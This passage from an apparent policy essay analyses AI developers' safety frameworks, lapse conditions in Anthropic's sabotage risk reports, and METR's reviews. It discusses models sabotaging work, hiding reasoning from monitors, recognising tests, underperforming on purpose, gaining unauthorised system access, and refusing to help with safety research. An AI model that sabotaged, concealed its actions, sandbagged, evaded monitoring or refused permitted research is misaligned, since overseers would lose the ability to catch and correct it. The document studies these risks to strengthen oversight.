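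Developers reply that precise tests become outdated faster than general descriptions. In 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, saying that such tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It now prefers to specify the argument a developer must make and the kinds of attacker that argument must address. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

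This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but it doesn't explain why the developer should also decide whether the result is good enough. Anthropic accepts this, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. But its own policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times.

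A vague threshold is also easier to move. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it no longer thought that level of ability justified ASL-3 safeguards. It may have been right, since a threshold set years ahead is partly a guess. But when a company both learns that a threshold was too low and stands to gain from raising it, outsiders can't easily tell which of the two led to the change.

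OpenAI is also revising its framework. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be at the Critical level, it said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the company's view that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fits its systems. In this case, approaching a threshold led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. The changes it had announced by then added monitoring and security requirements, and it still applied the old Critical threshold to Astra in September.

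*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives no overall verdict on Anthropic's rewrite because the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It considers honesty about constraints better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

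*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set the thresholds instead of companies. The agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Officials would still have to define abilities such as automated research, and would probably run into the problems that led Anthropic to revise its threshold twice in five months. But companies would have to persuade the agencies to change a threshold and could not change it themselves.

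### Attackers who improve while the model stays the same

All these thresholds measure the model, but a safeguard can also fail because attackers have gained better methods or tools. If someone publishes a jailbreak or better agent software after a release, a filter can stop working or the model can become more dangerous even though its weights stay the same. The developer can't detect either change from the threshold alone.

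The companies have dealt with part of this problem by fixing the date of the comparison. Anthropic measures how much a model helps with novel weapons relative to a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023, and OpenAI measures help with known weapons relative to the tools of 2021. A model therefore can't drop below the threshold merely because attackers can get similar help elsewhere. A fixed date makes the measurement of the model more stable, but it doesn't show how well attackers with today's tools can get past the filter.

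Developers rely on other measures alongside the thresholds to keep track of attackers' progress. Anthropic uses bug bounties, red teaming and threat intelligence to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks, and its regular risk reports cover all its public models, including older ones. OpenAI retests its safeguards against jailbreaks it has already found and has a team on call at all hours to deal with new ones. These measures can reveal that attackers can now defeat a safeguard, but the developer still has to notice in time. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation on known weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

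## Stating the conditions under which an assessment lapses

In a control evaluation, a red team plays the part of a hostile model. If the red team's best strategy succeeds once in 200 attempts, the developer concludes that the real model would succeed no more often than that.

This conclusion holds only while the red team is at least as good at sabotage as the model. A more capable model might find a strategy the red team never thought of and succeed half the time, without the test results revealing it. Korbak's *AI Control Safety Cases* proposes that the test rules give the red team more latitude as models become more capable. It also argues that human testers can't stand in for a superhuman model, because they would miss some of its attacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that one of its researchers played a hostile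 model inside Anthropic in 2026 and did better against the company's monitors than current models would.

A result like METR's stops being valid once models are as capable as the person who stood in for them. The developer can't know in advance when that will happen, but it can list lapse conditions, which are observations that would show that its argument no longer holds. Once someone makes one of these observations, the assessment is in doubt until the developer has reviewed it.

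### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published a detailed list of lapse conditions in an October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) uses "sabotage" for harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible.

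In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the existing level of risk, so they called it a "risk report". "Safety case" might have implied that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance. The company wrote the report as practice for the argument about misaligned goals that its policy then required at the AI R&D-4 threshold, which Opus 4 had not crossed.

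The assessment makes three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions. It is also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Anthropic then applies these claims to nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, stealing the model's own weights and distorting government decisions.

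The team had originally planned to make three independent arguments: that the model couldn't carry out sabotage, that it had no goals that would lead it to try, and that it would be caught if it did. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes why this failed. Without monitoring, models of that generation could already do considerable harm. Tests of their goals couldn't rule out rare misbehaviour in unusual situations, and no leading company had all the infrastructure it would need to be sure of catching a model that attempted sabotage.

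The finished assessment combines the arguments. Opus 4 is bad at concealment, so even modest monitoring would probably catch it after a few attempts, and Anthropic could then restrict it. This also makes the tests of its goals more believable, since a model that gives itself away so easily would struggle to fake good behaviour in hundreds of simulated situations. A model that was better at concealment would weaken both the monitoring and the tests, even if its intentions were no worse than Opus 4's.

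### What would put the assessment in doubt

Anthropic lists 13 claims the assessment relies on and gives at least one example of what would undermine each. The table below paraphrases six of them.

| What the assessment relies on | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| An audit like Opus 4's would still work on a new model | Reasoning gains worth at least three months of early-2025 progress, or a new mechanism that moves far more reasoning out of readable text |
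| The sabotage tests show what a model can do | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 |
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as many training episodes, or gains in pretraining equivalent to five times the compute |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a setting where sabotage is possible |
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use |
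| People take part in critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in some area, and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |

The condition on reasoning protects the alignment audit, the tests and interviews in which Anthropic looked for hidden goals. To fool the whole audit, a model would have to recognise nearly every test, behave well in all of them, and never write down that it was doing so. Anthropic thinks this was beyond Opus 4, but a better reasoner might manage it. Because the condition is defined by the early-2025 pace of progress, it takes effect sooner when progress speeds up. At twice that pace, a new model would meet it after six weeks.

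The amount of improvement that counts as three months of progress depends on the estimated rate of progress. Suppose evaluators measure reasoning by the length of task a model can reliably finish. If that length was tripling every year in early 2025, three months of progress would be a gain of about 32% (3^0.25). If it was doubling every four months, the gain would be about 68% (2^0.75). A new model with a 50% gain would meet the condition on the first estimate but not on the second. Anthropic expects any improvement much larger than three months' worth to require a full revision and a new approval, so the conversion matters most for models near the threshold.

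The condition on failure rates concerns three tests of a model's ability to commit sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. The second test measures whether a model can do deliberately poor research without getting caught, and the third measures how well it can time its misbehaviour to avoid inspections. The table shows how often Opus 4 succeeded in SHADE-Arena, and how often a model would have to succeed to have half Opus 4's failure rate.

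| What the monitor could see in SHADE-Arena | Opus 4's success rate | Its failure rate | Success rate that would meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning and its actions | 0% | 100% | Over 50% |
| Its actions, with no separate reasoning | 17% | 83% | Over 58.5% |
| Its actions, but not its private notes | 26% | 74% | Over 63% |

A model can improve substantially before it meets the condition. A model with private notes could more than double Opus 4's success rate, from 26% to 60%, without halving the failure rate. In one version of the timing test, however, Opus 4 already succeeded about 75% of the time, so a model would meet the condition at about 88%. Because the condition is based on the failure rate, it allows the least improvement where the model already does well. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it added a simpler warning threshold,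 a score of more than 60% on SHADE-Arena.

This condition can also apply without a new model. Anthropic was not confident that these tests had elicited Opus 4's full ability, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results. If someone found a much better way to elicit this kind of ability, Opus 4 might turn out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic would first have to decide whether the higher score reflected real ability or a flaw in the test, and it could favor the answer that suited it.

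The 0% in the table shows why a new form of hidden reasoning would matter so much. Models like Opus 4 work through hard problems in "extended thinking", text written before answering. When the monitor could read this text, Opus 4 kept mentioning its harmful task there, despite clear instructions not to. A model that reasoned mostly in internal calculations would leave no comparable text to read, so it could be harder to monitor than Opus 4 even if it were no more capable. Anthropic expects that such a change would usually require a full revision.

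The fivefold condition guards an argument based on experience with an earlier model. Neither very wide use of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4's predecessor, nor several person-years of research looking for dangerous goals in it had turned up a viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic considered the two models similar enough for that record to count in Opus 4's favour. Gradual progress also makes it less plausible that a model is only pretending to be unreliable, because both the hidden ability and the willingness to hide it would have had to appear between one model and the next. This becomes more plausible if the step between them is very large.

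Anthropic measures the fivefold increase from the previous model covered by the assessment, so two successive fourfold increases would multiply the training by 16 without meeting this condition. The condition on reasoning is a useful safeguard against this because it compares each new model with Opus 4 itself. The fivefold condition is a weaker claim than the sixfold compute buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024, because a model that stays under fivefold can still fall outside the assessment for other reasons.

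The minimum of 25 technical staff reflects how Anthropic expects to notice sabotage. Its automated monitoring was still at a pilot stage, and it regarded ordinary use by employees, who routinely report strange behaviour, as one of the main ways it would learn of an attempt. If each person who can see the model's work independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a particular act of sabotage, 25 people would all miss it about 7% of the time (0.9^25), whereas five people would all miss it 59% of the time. Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so the true benefit of adding people is probably smaller. Five people who read a model's work may also notice more than 25 people who only glance at it.

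Several other conditions concern the model's surroundings. The assessment would be in doubt if there were credible reports that a major government that uses Claude was letting any AI system heavily influence high-stakes decisions, or if another major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. It would also be in doubt if a model no more capable than Opus 4 copied weights out of the company. Unlike a capability threshold, lapse conditions can cover such changes because they apply to the whole argument, including its assumptions about where and how people use the model.

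Another condition concerns models that hide their abilities. If a model's performance on risky tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then slowly declined for no clear reason, Anthropic would probably investigate whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic requires an audit of every widely used new model, except for small "patches". A patch must take less than 5% of the computing used to fine-tune the model Anthropic had already evaluated, and Anthropic must not expect it to change how well the model follows the company's intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that small amounts of fine-tuning can change this behaviour significantly, so the size limit alone would offer little protection. The exemption therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's expectation, which it does not have to test.

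### Why Opus 4.1 was inside the scope and two newer models were not

In an appendix, Anthropic reviews the 13 claims for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, and finds that all still hold. Before releasing the model, it ran a shorter audit made up of automated interviews, published tests of harmful behaviour under pressure, and SHADE-Arena. Anthropic found no major new reasons for concern, and the model showed no improvement at SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.1 was moderately better at long tasks, but its extended thinking worked in much the same way. For six of the claims, including those about security and government use, Anthropic notes only that the new release changes nothing.

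The argument for a shorter audit is reasonable for a model built to be so similar. But it relies on the similarity that the audit is partly meant to confirm. The public also can't examine the comparison in full because Anthropic redacted some details.

The assessment did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says this was because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models had greater evaluation awareness, meaning they were better at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 often knew when it was being tested, and Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it did not trust one set of tests of Haiku 4.5 for the same reason. The assessment relied on Opus 4 being unable to both recognise tests consistently and hide that it had recognised them, and Anthropic could not assume this of the newer models.

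None of the numerical conditions covers evaluation awareness. Haiku 4.5 fell outside the assessment because Anthropic judged that the existing argument didn't deal with this problem well. The company was willing to apply the assessment's limits to its own products even when no numerical condition required it. Much depends on that willingness, because a company that wanted to keep Haiku 4.5 in scope could have pointed out that the model met none of the numerical conditions.

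Anthropic said that covering the two models would take "at least minor revisions". Their exclusion meant only that the argument written for Opus 4 did not establish that they were safe, not that they were dangerous. It also did not require Anthropic to withdraw them. The pilot report had no formal effect under the company's policy, and both models were already on the market when it came out.

Timing is a more general problem. According to Bowman, the exercise took about six months, much of it spent consulting hundreds of people to learn who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. Yet one lapse condition allows for only three months of progress. If models kept improving at the early-2025 pace, a team that took six months per assessment would still be assessing one model when its successor fell outside the assessment's scope. Bowman expects later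 assessments to be faster because they can build on the first. If they aren't, a company applying the conditions will mostly find that it has no current assessment of its newest model.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that the risk from other models within the report's stated scope would also be low, and that Opus 4.1 was within that scope. METR raised three significant issues and nine minor ones but thought none of them changed the main conclusion. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version of the report and answered its questions.

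Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR objected that this is imprecise about which tasks it rules out, and suggested stating their length instead. If Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its intentions during any task that takes a skilled person an hour, testers could give a newer model hour-long tasks and see whether the claim still held. With only the word "complex", they can't tell whether a model that conceals its intentions for 20 minutes has passed the limit.

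METR's reviewers also doubted that the claim covers simple reasoning. A model might learn during training to recognise a test, or to keep quiet about a bad motive, without writing anything down. They thought this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, given its limited abilities and the experience with earlier models. But the lapse conditions don't cover this possibility, because Anthropic's condition on hidden reasoning refers to a qualitatively new mechanism, and the reasoning that worried the reviewers could happen in a model of the existing design.

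METR's questions also uncovered a mistake. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but when METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning weaker evidence that it has no bad intentions. Anthropic revised the report and moved away from this kind of training in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Readers of the public version could not have found the mistake, because it came from a misunderstanding inside the company.

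### Which conditions an outsider could check

The condition on sabotage tests is one of the easier ones for outsiders to track, if the company publishes its scores. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on all three tests, so a reader can compare the results with those for Opus 4, but can't tell how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability. Outsiders can also measure a public model's reasoning with their own tests, though they may disagree with Anthropic about how many months of progress a gain represents.

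Researchers with access to a model can partly check whether it has dangerous goals. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, which probably left fewer chances to see whether they would sabotage it. Finding sabotage in a test like this can put the assessment in doubt, but finding none in one setting can't establish that a model has no dangerous goals.

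Another condition is whether a dangerous model could get through the entire audit. Researchers study this with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a particular flaw. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company so it could test whether its audits would expose them. Outside groups could run similar studies on open models, but would need to know Anthropic's audit methods well. The choice of flaw also matters. METR considered the company's earlier trials weak evidence because their flaws were broad and easy to trigger, while an audit is most likely to miss subtle or rare ones.

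The public can check very little about training or internal use. It can't count training episodes, find out how many employees see a model's work, or tell whether people still review critical safety research. The fivefold limit and the minimum of 25 staff are among the most precise conditions in the table, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic on both. Journalism and official announcements make government use somewhat more visible, but secret use might go undiscovered.

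Even a reviewer with special access has to rely on the company for much of this. METR received Anthropic's estimates of how far training had scaled up but could not directly verify them. It also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model did not do large amounts of hidden reasoning between one piece of visible text and the next. METR can't publish the answers. It interviewed one employee to check them and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is some reassurance but covers only what that employee knew.

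An outside reviewer can still examine the list of conditions. When Anthropic reused most of the table for Opus 4.6, it dropped the condition about other AI developers using Claude at scale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that the case against sabotage at those companies would be substantially weaker if such use began. METR was still reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in November 2026, according to its list of updates.

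In its first review, METR also recommended that Anthropic predict how well its models will perform before testing them. Publishing these predictions would make some of the conditions easier to check. If Anthropic had published a forecast of how a gradual successor to Opus 4 should score on the sabotage tests, anyone could have compared it with the results in the next system card. A score far above the forecast would have suggested a jump in ability, even to readers who didn't know how much computing power was behind the model.

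## Assessing every new model afresh

Lapse conditions indicate when an old assessment may no longer cover a developer's newest model. A stricter view is that an assessment covers only the models examined, so the developer should assess each new one afresh. Anthropic moved towards this view during 2026 and gave the best argument for it. In February, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described alignment, meaning how well a model's goals and behaviour match its developer's intentions, as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning". The assessment therefore "does not trivially extend" to similar later models.

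### Why a similar model may behave differently

A developer can often guess roughly what a slightly larger model will be able to do, because abilities tend to grow with the amount of training. It is harder to guess what the model will be inclined to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes several ways small features of training can affect a model's inclinations. If training accidentally rewards a model for passing a software test without solving the problem, the model may cheat in the same way in real use or develop a broader habit of misbehaving. Training examples that look harmless individually can also teach the wrong lesson as a group, for instance if they include too many refusals and too few cases where the model should help. Somebody could also poison the data on purpose. In the February report, Anthropic says this could change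 a model's alignment substantially even if its abilities and the company's training methods stayed the same.

Even successive versions of one model may differ in ways that matter to an assessment. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview, in rare cases, actively hid what they were doing, and it reports this only of the earlier versions.

A list of lapse conditions also covers only the changes its writers thought of. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell outside the assessment because of its skill at recognising tests, but Anthropic's 2025 list had no numerical condition for that skill.

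In practice, Anthropic relies partly on evidence from earlier models when it assesses a new one. Its case for Opus 4.6 begins with the claim that any model it trains by its standard methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from the record of earlier models. Anthropic adds that the argument cannot show in advance that all future models are safe. It works only if the previous model had similar training and was not much less capable, and if the people closely monitoring that model saw no warning signs.

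Older models also help assess new ones. Opus 4.5 and its predecessors ran or scored parts of the Opus 4.6 audit. Anthropic trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking their output, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. If that trust was misplaced, the error would carry over into the new model's assessment.

### From a table of conditions to a general warning

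The February report kept most of the 2025 table but measured gains in reasoning and sabotage ability relative to Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4. Anthropic could justify the new baseline because it had assessed Opus 4.6 in its own right.

About eight weeks later, the update on Mythos Preview repeated the warning about fine-tuning but had no table. In it, Anthropic says it will probably redo its analysis for new training runs "that could plausibly change our overall risk assessment". This is also a lapse condition, but a vague one, because someone has to judge whether a new model's assessment could come out differently before doing it, and Anthropic gives no figures to guide that judgement. With February's table, an outsider could at least check whether a new model scored above 60% on the sabotage test SHADE-Arena.

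The table might not have helped much with Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic says the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is larger than the gaps between previous releases, so the February assessment probably stopped being valid within two months. Because of the gap, Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models and was less confident in its studies of deliberately misaligned models, which had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 models.

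The April update sets an upper limit of a kind. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For example, its screening of training exercises had not caught every faulty one in time, and it had not measured how well the screening worked. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks in a model of this ability, but says that work this careless would not be good enough for a more capable one. It does not say how much more capable, so a reader can't tell whether the next model would need better procedures or only another run of the existing ones.

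Anthropic expects risk to rise as models become more capable. Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, yet the company rated it riskier than any predecessor because it was more capable. A much more capable model that behaved equally well would probably get a still higher risk rating. Safeguards therefore have to improve faster than they did before, and a developer that repeated the same assessment with the same safeguards should expect a worse result.

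The scope of the April update also depended on who was using the model. Anthropic left out sabotage at other AI companies and in governments, which it had covered in February, because Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers. A wider release would have called for more analysis even if the model had stayed the same.

### A report with a coverage date

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, but the report covers only the period up to 15 July, so it excludes a model finished on 16 July. Its misalignment section focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

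Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff were already using the model heavily and that Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. If Anthropic assessed models only on release, it might never have published an assessment of this one. Setting a coverage date instead means assessing every relevant model the company has on that day.

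| Assessment | Main models | What it offers for later models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 | 13 claims, with examples of what would undermine each |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 13 claims again, with Opus 4.6 as the new baseline |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | A general warning, and an expectation of redoing the analysis |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | A short section on the future and four stated limitations |

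August's "Looking forward" section takes up less than two pages, so it has little room for a table like February's, which spread over three. The four limitations are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, that they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misbehaviour confined to particular situations might be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects. These are mostly reasons why the present assessment could be wrong. A lapse condition is more useful to someone watching the next model, because it gives them something to look for.

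### What depends on limited covert capabilities

Anthropic's case in August starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly undermine the oversight that people use to assess and restrain them. This takes skills such as reasoning without writing thoughts down, keeping secrets, acting carefully and decisively, and hiding abilities in tests. In April, Anthropic examined these skills in Mythos Preview and concluded that the model still struggled with subtlety, though less than its predecessors.

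Anthropic had measured one of these skills in February. Without any written reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person roughly 2.4 minutes. When the testers repeated each problem five times in the prompt, the figure rose to 3.3 minutes. Opus 4.5 had about the same results. A model that can do so little reasoning without writing it down would find it hard to plan a long deception without leaving traces in its text.

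The claim matters so much because it supports both halves of the argument. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic uses tests of covert capabilities to judge both how far it can trust its evidence about the model's goals and whether its monitoring would catch an attempt. The table below shows how the other seven claims in the August report would be affected if the first were false. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour in most situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some.

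| Claim in the August report | If models do have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Partly survives, but the known cases may be only those the model failed to hide |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Loses most of its support |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weakens, since a model could conceal the situations that set it off |
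| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Weakens, except for clumsy or reckless acts that the model does not try to hide |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Fails where the safeguard has to notice what the model is doing |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Mostly survives |
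| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Weakens, since a planted goal would be harder to find |

Claim 3, which Anthropic supports with four kinds of evidence, is weakened most. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to rate pervasive misalignment as "unlikely". Its research on deliberately bad training and its review of the actual training process justify only "somewhat unlikely". Only the two stronger kinds of evidence rely on models being poor at concealment. A model that is good at concealment could pass the alignment assessment while having dangerous goals. The record of earlier models would still be true of those models, but the new one would differ from them in its skill at concealment, which matters most here.

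An example with invented numbers shows why a shared weakness is worse than two separate ones. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10% chance of having a severe hidden goal. An audit misses one such model in ten and never fails a harmless one, so a model that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of having such a goal. If monitoring would fail to stop such a model 40% of the time, the overall risk is about 0.4%. Now suppose the model is good at concealment, so the audit misses nine such models in ten and monitoring fails 90% of the time. The overall risk rises to about 8%, nearly 19 times as much. If only the audit had become less reliable, the risk would have been under 4%.

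The first claim is also hard to confirm with tests alone, because a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on them. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review is least reassuring if the claim is false.

### Why the rating rose, and how METR reviewed it

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a separate incident during testing by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic still thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low".

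The change in wording therefore doesn't measure the change in risk very well. Anthropic had already judged in April that the risk was higher than before, but it kept the rating at "very low". A verbal scale this coarse can hide a real increase for months and then make a borderline judgement look like a large change.

Models' behavior in tests led to the higher rating. February's table included a condition for an audited model attempting an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise the risk. It is debatable whether these incidents would have met that condition. In the three cases Anthropic reported, the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. A fresh assessment allowed the company to count the incidents without first deciding whether they were egregious.

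Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers with this access can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence as the company describes it, but they are unlikely to find a mistake in the description. METR found one such mistake in 2025, about pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, by questioning the company. This limitation is important for the claim about covert capabilities, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried to bring those capabilities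 out.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though it admitted that it was less confident. Two informed assessors could therefore disagree about whether models had passed a limit, even when the list of models and the date were fixed.

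### OpenAI's proposal for checks during training

A developer that waits for a finished model before assessing it has already spent the money to train it, and may have staff eager to use it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would move the check earlier by calling for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

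The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A check during training makes sense if alignment depends on the details of fine-tuning, since those details change as the run goes on. It also lets the developer stop before the model becomes more capable. But the documentation describes the model as it is when the run pauses, and further training is meant to change it, so the developer has to claim that its safeguards will hold for at least the next stretch of training.

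OpenAI had already delayed one run in this way. In August, it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Small runs are a sensible precaution, but they help only if the results carry over to the large one. Anthropic's warning about fine-tuning and its concern about sudden changes with scale are both reasons to doubt this. OpenAI was also still working on a framework to put the guidelines into force, so they described what it thought developers should do more than what it had committed to do.

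### What is lost without a forecast

The main drawback of assessing each model afresh is that the developer gets no advance warning that its safeguards will become inadequate. It finds out only when it already has a model for which the safety argument fails. A capability threshold or a lapse condition can be wrong, but it gives the developer a reason to prepare a stronger safeguard while the current one still works.

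Reassessment may also come after the model is in use. Anthropic deployed both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview internally before releasing them, and it published the Opus 4.6 report after the launch. It argued in February that small-scale use before an assessment is complete would not seriously undermine its conclusions, provided people or monitors oversee any actions with real-world effects. The August report describes a review before a model goes into internal use. These measures reduce the danger inside the company, but outsiders cannot evaluate an assessment they have not seen. SiliconANGLE puts the interval between risk reports at three to six months. If the next report also takes a month to publish, outsiders might wait four to seven months for an account of an unreleased model that went into use just after the last coverage date.

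Outside reviews add further delay. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March, 26 days before Anthropic's update on the much more capable Mythos Preview. When METR published its review of the July models in October, it had already evaluated an early version of their successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged on 23 September that this version was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but this judgement became public only with the model's release on 9 November.

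A new assessment can also miss a problem with an old safeguard. When Anthropic published its February Risk Report, its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats since the previous May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Supporters of reassessment can reply that a late but accurate description is better than a forecast that gives false confidence. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of the regular reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose. The risk of false confidence is a good argument against treating a model as safe because it meets a list of old conditions. It is a weaker argument against publishing such a list, since a developer can name the changes that worry it and still examine every new model. A developer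 that makes no forecast also gives outsiders less to check, because they cannot later show that its expectations were wrong.

By November, Anthropic seems to have found a quicker way to reassess models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the relevant section of the Mythos 5.2 system card as an alignment risk update "as a delta", meaning that it covers what has changed since an earlier assessment. This could shorten the delay considerably. But such an update is only as reliable as the developer's judgement about what has stayed the same, and if alignment is as sensitive to fine-tuning as Anthropic believes, that judgement also needs evidence from the new model.

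## Whether a result against one attacker holds against a stronger one

A developer that assesses each new model afresh still has to decide what its tests imply about attackers stronger than its testers. A claim limited to what it tested may not cover the attackers it is most worried about, but a broader claim requires a rule for extrapolating beyond the tested range.

### Three rules for setting the claimed range

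The simplest rule is to hire testers who are stronger than the real adversary. Clymer and colleagues rely on it in their misuse safety case, where professionals stand in for novices. The claimed range then ends below the tested limit, so the developer doesn't have to extrapolate to stronger attackers. But the rule works only if such testers are available. A company can easily hire people who are better at jailbreaking than a novice with $30,000, but it can't hire a state intelligence agency or test with a model that hasn't been built yet.

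A developer can instead test against attackers of several strengths, fit a curve to the results and extend it to stronger ones. Clymer and colleagues also do this with their effort curves. The curve can cover attackers whom nobody can hire, if it keeps its shape beyond the tested range.

The most cautious rule is to claim nothing beyond what was tested, but it is hard to apply literally. After a 40-hour trial, the developer could say nothing about an attacker who works for 41 hours, although there is no reason to expect the safeguard to fail in the 41st hour. Safety engineers have some sympathy for the rule. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. On this view, a red team's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence even within the tested range.

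### Two curves through the same results

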